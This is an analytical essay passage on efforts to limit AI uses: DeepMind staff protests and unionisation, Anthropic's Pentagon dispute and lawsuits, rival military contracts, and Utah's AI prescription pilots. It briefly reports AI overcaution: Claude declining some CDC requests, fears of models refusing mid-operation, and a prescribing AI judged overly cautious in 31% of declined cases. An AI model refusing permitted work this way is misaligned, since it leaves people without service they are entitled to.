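One DeepMind researcher said in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that staff leverage had never been very direct and came from making a controversial project more trouble for the company than it was worth. Employees can do that most easily if they are hard to replace, able to organise, and able to delay something the company needs. It also helps if there is one identifiable contract for managers to drop. All these conditions held to some degree at Google in 2018, and the contract staff objected to was small.

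Current and former employees attribute much of the change to layoffs and to managers' hopes that AI will replace engineers. That is plausible for Google as a whole, where people who fear for their jobs may hesitate to sign a letter, but it fits DeepMind less well. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and worries a great deal about people leaving. The researchers who build Gemini were still scarce in April 2026, but they had made no organised threat to leave.

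Google has also made it harder for its employees to find one another. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Breese reports that when Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who later resigned, posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, moderators deleted the ones containing the word "genocide", citing aggressive language. Yet Turner found 250 signers in a day or two, partly by writing privately to people who had reacted to a message with a heart. A determined organiser could still reach sympathetic colleagues quickly, but it was harder to reach the tens of thousands of employees who weren't already following the issue.

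Secrecy made this worse, because Google never announced the contract internally. Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat, and many employees didn't know about the letter or the deal, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. In 2018 the protesters knew about a running contract with an end date, and had about three months to build pressure before Google decided. In 2026 they could only guess at the timing of the deal they were trying to stop, and most of them heard about it too late to delay it.

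Employees' leverage also depends on the product. Maven needed people at Google to adapt the company's tools to drone footage, so their refusal could have slowed it down. Gemini is a general-purpose model that thousands of people improve for ordinary customers, and the military gets much of the benefit whether or not they approve. An engineer who doesn't want to help the Pentagon has to stop working on Gemini altogether.

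Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though it had competitors willing to do the work, so managers' point that competitors have already accepted the same terms describes nothing new. The bigger change is in how the government treats a company that refuses. By leaving Maven, Google lost a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. After Anthropic's refusal in 2026, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Google had many government contracts and was fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government, so it had good reason to fear similar treatment, and even 9,000 signatures might not have outweighed that fear.

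Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest supports this explanation. Google pulled out despite the same layoffs, closed forums and willing rivals. The contest was plainly about weapons, and leaving it carried no known threat of punishment. This is only one case, and Google's motive is uncertain, but it suggests the company could still turn down military work when refusing carried little risk.

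### The case for management

Google's managers can argue that they were right to ignore the letters. In a democracy, elected governments decide how to defend the country, and they answer to voters, legislatures and courts. If a few hundred unelected engineers can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, they hold a power over national defence that voters cannot take away. The military also needs to know that a tool it relies on will remain available during a war, which is why the memory of Maven bothered Pentagon officials.

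According to Turner, Hassabis also argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail over authoritarian ones. He doubts that formal oversight boards would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and believes that responsible people can do more good by staying involved in decisions. Google says publicly that it is proud to support national security as part of a broad group of AI and cloud firms.

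More than 99% of Alphabet's staff signed neither the February letter nor the April one, and some of them surely support the contract. Surveys suggest that AI workers are less hostile to the military than one might guess from the protests. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed 160 American AI professionals and found that most felt neutral or positive about Pentagon-funded work. But views depend heavily on the purpose of the work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) found that more than half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while very few strongly opposed work on military logistics.

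A contract for any lawful purpose covers both, so these surveys can't show how many of Google's staff would accept it. The number of employees who stay silent can't show this either, because they include supporters and people who don't care, but also people who never heard about the deal and people who remember the dismissals of 2024. A secret ballot that gave employees the contract's terms would settle the question much better than either side's claims about the majority.

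The democratic argument is persuasive against employees who want to sabotage a lawful operation or secretly disable a model, but weaker against those who only want their company to decline a contract. Voters can authorise the government to do something without obliging every company to help. The law also lags behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may lawfully buy people's data from brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles, which would amount to mass surveillance. And many of the protesters work in London and cannot vote in the elections that are supposed to hold the Pentagon to account.

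Turner argues that Google had options between total refusal and total compliance. It could have offered a contract that allowed missile defence, for example, but ruled out targeting without human control. Turner drafted 25 pages of such terms, including a review body that would report to the chief scientist and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff, who hadn't given Turner an assessment by the time Google signed. Turner also asks what Hassabis's involvement achieved, given that the contract contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons. Hassabis could answer that the terms would have been worse without him, though they were still weaker than OpenAI's.

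### Resignations

After the contract, some employees gave up on persuading the company. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director left in June over the military contracts, describing the decision as "unavoidable". Turner also left. Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, used up sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20.

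None of these departures changed the contract, but Liguori's did lead to a concession. Her employment agreement barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life, and she criticised it anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who spoke out. This was a gain for future whistleblowers, who matter a great deal when contracts are secret. But Google gave up little compared with dropping a Pentagon contract, and suing a new mother for objecting to a war would have been terrible publicity.

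An employee who resigns also can no longer protest from inside the company. Liguori had been part of the effort to form a union at DeepMind, and after she left she could no longer vote in the union ballot.

### What a union could add

The union drive at Google DeepMind began after Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons in February 2025, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In May 2026, staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They want Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* that the union would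 also negotiate over redundancies caused by automation.

The organisers announced that 98% had voted in favour, but only members of the Communication Workers Union had taken part. The union announced in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that Google had turned down voluntary recognition on May 19 and agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The talks failed. A union official said management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

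On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee must first decide whether they have enough support for a ballot. Between 1,000 and 1,200 employees would be eligible, depending on the report, and the organisers hope that more than half will vote. As of December 1 the ballot had not taken place. A recent change in the law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, which may help them recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has already agreed to admit a third union, Prospect, to its UK offices.

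Winning the ballot would not by itself give the staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind says employees may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law largely supports the company. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a union that wins recognition through the committee can make an employer negotiate about pay, hours and holidays, but anything further needs the employer's consent. The staff would therefore have to push Google into a wider agreement.

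Employees could regain the power to delay, which the letters lacked, by striking. The union has talked of "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini, and Liguori thinks AI companies couldn't withstand one because their systems need constant maintenance. But British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as their own terms of employment and duties. Staff who struck to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract might lose that protection. They would have a stronger claim to it if they struck for the right to refuse assignments, which makes that demand more useful.

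A right to refuse would improve on a letter. Employees could turn down a military project without giving up their salary, so people who would never resign might use the right. If it became part of individual employment contracts, a court could enforce it, and Google couldn't remove it by editing a web page. Staff could also justify asking what a project was for, because nobody can refuse work on moral grounds without knowing its purpose.

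Google could still give the refused work to someone else in London, or to someone in California, where the agreement would not apply. The right to refuse would also have little effect on Gemini itself, because an engineer who improves the model's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military. The right would matter most for work that the military specifically needs, such as changing Gemini's safety filters at the government's request. The Pentagon would have to wait if only a few people knew how to do that safely and most of them refused.

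## Can a company keep a limit on military use when its rivals accept the contract?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, a refusal many Google employees wanted from their own company. The government declared the company a security risk the next day. By May, eight other companies had agreed to supply the military's classified networks. Only Anthropic had turned the terms down, according to Fortune (2026).

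### From negotiation to blacklist

Until then the military had been a satisfied customer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms always banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans and could not see how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

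In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction so that it could offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on February 24 he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

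Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it.

Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that today's models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets alone. He also said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and offered to help develop them. This is a much weaker commitment than the 2018 pledge, which uses the word "never", because Anthropic could drop its limit without contradicting itself as soon as it judged the models good enough.

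The surveillance limit is based on principle. Amodei argued that agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data without a warrant and use AI to turn it into detailed profiles only because the law has not caught up. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides apparently disagreed about what the law already forbids.

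On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

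### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model it had delivered, because delivered models don't change and the company cannot access them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. But Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

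A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish its views on AI regulation.

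Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep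 Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors supply. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its sales to civilian agencies, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

A manufacturer usually knows better than its customers how its product fails. If a company warns an air force that its engine will seize above a certain temperature, nobody accuses it of taking over air strategy. Anthropic gave a similar warning about using Claude in autonomous weapons. It had tested the model and expected it to make mistakes that could kill the wrong people, including American soldiers.

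The company could also say that it had taken nothing away from the military. The two limits had applied since the Pentagon became a customer, and Amodei knew of no mission they had hindered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

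The surveillance limit needs a different defence, because understanding language models gives no special insight into how much privacy citizens should have. In setting this limit, Anthropic is more like a printer who declines to print a lawful pamphlet, since the customer can go elsewhere. Voters lose no power over policy when one supplier declines, but they might if every capable supplier did.

### The case for the government

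Hegseth and his supporters start from the same democratic argument as Google's managers, that a supplier with its own rules overrides choices that belong to elected officials. The problem also grows with the number of suppliers. An officer planning an operation with software from eight companies would need to know eight sets of private restrictions, and the companies might interpret them differently from the officer.

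As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call during a missile attack could be very dangerous. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The appeals court's opinion cites press reports that this was the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to what Claude had done.

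Another risk is that a model suddenly refuses a request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but no test can cover everything that happens in a war.

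All this is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because the Pentagon let OpenAI keep more technical control. Anthropic delivered finished models that it could not alter or shut down. OpenAI runs its safety system itself, on its own terms, and can update it while the military is using the model. The government can reply that OpenAI has less reason to interfere because it agreed to all lawful uses. But then the risk comes from Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon, and the label punishes a supplier for saying openly what it will not do, since a less candid supplier with the same objections would have escaped it.

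### What the rivals signed

Claude was the only AI model on the military's most sensitive systems until xAI agreed to supply Grok for them, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Axios published the news on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, so Hegseth already had a replacement when he made the threat. OpenAI reached a deal within hours of the deadline. Google signed in April, and on May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use".

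| Company | What the military may do | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the terms it defended) | Most things, with two exceptions | Forbidden | Mass surveillance forbidden | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery |
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | Intentional surveillance forbidden since March 2 | OpenAI |
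| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Discouraged without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance discouraged, on the same condition | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "all lawful use" | No published limit | No published limit | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection | "lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public |

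In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published the key passages of its contract and claimed that they protect people better than Anthropic's old contract did. The weapons clause states in binding terms that the model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but the ban applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026), a US senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no American law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons. The clause therefore obliges the Pentagon to follow rules that it largely writes itself, and its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves each attack.

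OpenAI says the contract locks in those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the ban by changing its policy. But in the passage OpenAI published, the ban includes no date. The only Pentagon policy with a date is the weapons directive, and that date appears in a sentence about testing.

OpenAI relies more on delivering the model only through cloud servers, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This would make it harder to use the model in a drone that must keep hunting for targets after an enemy jams its radio. It would do much less to stop a model on a distant server from choosing targets and sending the coordinates to simpler drones. OpenAI also promises to keep its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". These engineers will help the government and improve the system, but the published terms don't require them, or anyone else,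 to approve a strike.

Anthropic's contract clearly banned the two uses, but the company could not have detected a violation. OpenAI can run software that looks for misuse and may end its contract if it finds a breach, but much of what Anthropic feared would not breach that contract.

Google's wording is weaker still, since it lists uses the model "is not intended for" and "should not be used for". It does name the choice of targets as something people should oversee, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. But The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said such language only signals disapproval, and that ignoring it would not breach the contract.

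The terms of most of the May agreements remain secret. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI better terms than it had offered Anthropic, Anthropic's refusal led to better terms for the next company. If Anthropic turned down the same terms that OpenAI accepted, the two companies simply disagreed about how much protection those terms gave.

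### The boycott and OpenAI's second draft

Customers reacted faster than the courts. People angry about OpenAI's deal urged one another to delete ChatGPT, and TechCrunch reported in *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026) that US uninstalls of the app nearly quadrupled on February 28 compared with the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. The one-day jump in uninstalls shows that people were angry, but it doesn't measure how many paying subscribers left or how many came back a month later.

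On March 2 OpenAI announced new contract wording. The original text had forbidden only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new text prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers personal data bought from commercial sources, the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. Any work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA would require a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the original announcement.

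This is the clearest sign that Anthropic's refusal affected the conduct of a company that had not refused. The cause could have been the boycott, criticism from OpenAI's own staff or the attention that Amodei's statement drew to purchased data, and the events came too close together to separate their effects. The improvement is limited because the word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that agencies collect while looking for something else, and OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause. ChatGPT's American users clearly had a more direct personal interest in surveillance than in weapons.

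### What the refusal cost

Most figures for Anthropic's losses come from Anthropic. It told the California court that if the full set of measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. The documented damage is smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September Anthropic was saying the label had already cost it billions.

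Anthropic's revenue still grew enormously. The company announced in April that it was running at over $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Sympathetic customers may have contributed, but demand for AI that writes software was rising fast anyway, and there is no good way to tell how much the refusal added. The lost Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue at the April rate, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. The attempt to drive away everyone else who worked with the government was the greater threat, and a smaller company might not have survived long enough for a judge to hear its case.

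The military seems never to have been without an AI supplier. Hegseth allowed six months to replace Claude, and the armed forces used it in the Iran war, which began the day after he announced the ban. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that government workers and contractors kept using Claude after the March injunction. By the time of the May agreements, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, so they may have served to pressure the company as well as to protect the Pentagon's access to AI.

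Yet parts of the same government still wanted a product that only Anthropic had. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Amodei and senior White House officials also discussed working together. A supplier with a clearly better product is harder to replace, so it can more easily keep an unpopular limit, but only until a competitor catches up.

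Anthropic kept its limit and faced consequences for doing so. The limit mostly failed as a norm among suppliers. Companies that had not taken such a stand accepted lawful use as the standard within weeks, and only OpenAI is known to have won a binding restriction that does more than refer to existing rules.

### How well AI companies keep other promises

The Pentagon dispute was unusual because a powerful customer openly demanded that a company abandon a promise. Usually, nobody checks whether a company keeps its promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments to assess public evidence that each company did what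 it promised.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

The researchers scored only what companies disclosed, so a company that published nothing about its security could get a zero even if that security was excellent. One that writes good reports might score better than it deserves. The scores also can't show how a company behaves when keeping its promises becomes expensive. They do show that two years after companies made their promises at the White House, outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had kept them.

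Anthropic weakened a major promise in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. In 2023 it had promised not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. In its new policy of February 2026, it no longer made that commitment unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to hold back alone while competitors raced ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

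There is a serious argument for both decisions. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will lead the field and it will lose its influence over them. But every company can reason this way, and a promise that a company drops when competitors don't match it offers protection only when they do. What Anthropic stood to lose by keeping each promise probably explains much of the difference in its conduct. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing a contract worth a fraction of a percent of its revenue, even if the punishment turned out to be far worse. Halting training could have lost the company its place among the leading laboratories.

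### A limit for every laboratory

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way around this problem. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A company that held back under such an agreement would not fall behind its rivals, as long as they joined and kept to it.

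The companies would need some way to measure how far a model had gone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually appeared. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation, and companies can use it to compare models with one another and with people on a single scale.

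Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model far better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay under the limit while its models grew more powerful.

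Kaplan's objection applies to the proposed measure of capability and doesn't rule out a shared limit. A set of difficult practical tasks would measure more of what matters, but laboratories could train for those too, so an outside body would probably have to keep the tasks secret and run the tests. Even a perfect measure would not resolve the Pentagon dispute, because a model doesn't have to be smarter than people to select targets or sort through purchased location data. Laboratories could respect every limit on capability and still disagree about how customers may use their models.

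## Do professional rules that require a human decision hold better than signatures?

Replacing someone is harder in a licensed profession, because any replacement must follow the same rules. In the United States, for example, only licensed clinicians may prescribe medicines.

### What a licence adds to a promise

A licence is permission, which the state can take away, to do something that is illegal for everyone else, such as prescribing drugs, flying an airliner or ruling on a lawsuit. A signatory of the 2018 weapons pledge who changes their mind risks some embarrassment, but a doctor who lets unlicensed people prescribe under their name can lose the right to practise. An injured patient can also sue. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). So even a doctor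 with no views about AI has a reason to read a prescription before signing it.

Licensing also interrupts the chain reaction in which each engineer stops complying because a colleague has. A doctor who hears that someone else broke the rule still faces the same penalty for breaking it. But legislatures, not the profession, write licensing laws, and they can let officials suspend them. A suspension removes the penalty for a whole group of people at once.

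### Medical declarations and medical laws

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, gives the profession's position in its broadest form in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). The statement calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. Approval by another user of the software is not enough.

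Yet under the preamble, AI may "perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks, provided humans remain accountable. Renewing a long-standing prescription for blood-pressure tablets could easily be such a task, so a company that automates renewals and the doctors who want to stop it can both quote the statement to support their position.

The World Medical Association can't license or discipline anyone, and governments are free to ignore it. Together with bodies representing 47 million health professionals, it told the World Health Organization that AI must support the relationship between patients and professionals, not replace it. The American Medical Association took a similar position in June 2026, when it adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The Washington State Medical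 Association also wants fully licensed physicians to supervise any AI system that makes clinical decisions (WSMA, *Ensuring Physician Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*).

A law can bind companies that disagree with the doctors. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to process requests for treatment and even to approve care without human review. But only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The law thus requires a human for the decisions in which a mistake can save the insurer money.

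### Utah's waiver

Utah, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 creating a state office that can suspend rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

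A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about whether the medicine is working, other medicines they take, side effects, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including vitamin E, antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

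The state's licensing division agreed to take no action against Doctronic for doing this without a licence. It also promised not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, has no contact with the patient, and whose only role is "being the named prescriber". A doctor's name can therefore appear on a prescription that the doctor had no part in deciding. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

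In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, announced that Utah would let its AI issue first prescriptions, starting with acne. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes stages much like Doctronic's.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each renewal for the first 250 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients |
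| 2 | The AI issues renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review all of them afterwards | The AI issues prescriptions for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews all of them at least weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every side effect and every case the AI refers |

A human is in the loop only in stage 1. After that, a patient could be taking the wrong medicine for several days before a doctor looks at the case. Nolla can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval, after it has reached 95% agreement with physicians and had no serious adverse events.

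Doctronic was still in stage 1 in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

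For every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would agree with about 22. The AI would hold back the other 280, including about 87 that a physician would have renewed. The 97% figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned and could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

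About three months in, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Stage 1 is too small to reveal rare harms. If a treatment seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. With 250 patients and no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. Nolla's first 100 patients could rule out only rates above about 3%. These limits apply to the AI and the doctors working together, since a doctor could stop a dangerous prescription before it went out.

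### What the doctors could do about it

Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live. On April 20 the board asked the state to suspend it immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because side effects and interactions change and a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

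The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical specialists had vetted the plan. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and that the board was advisory, and said it should have acted in a public meeting. Board chair Alan Smith described the message as "no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

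Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, also backed suspension, while the American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, pressed for strong safeguards. The state later set up a joint working group with the board. Slides from the State of Utah list several changes to the pilot, including outside checks on the company's data, stronger requirements for continuity of care, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. Doctors' calls for more safety may have contributed to these changes, though ordinary monitoring could have led to the same ones.

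The programme grew despite the protest. A further agreement lets a company called Legion renew psychiatric prescriptions. By October Utah had four AI pilots, and two large employers of doctors, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Even a well-organised boycott by doctors would have struggled, because Doctronic needed only a few physicians to review its first 250 patients and already had more than 100 in Utah in its telehealth network. Licensing prevents a company from replacing boycotting doctors with people outside the profession, but the company can still use any licensed doctor who is willing. The threat of discipline would normally make those doctors careful, but the waiver removed that threat for doctors who only lend their names.

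Companies can also choose a state with favourable rules. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly for its mature programme for waiving rules, and that they had talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming can waive rules too, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The federal Food and Drug Administration could still intervene, because it oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. ABC News reported that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

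### Two pilots in the cockpit

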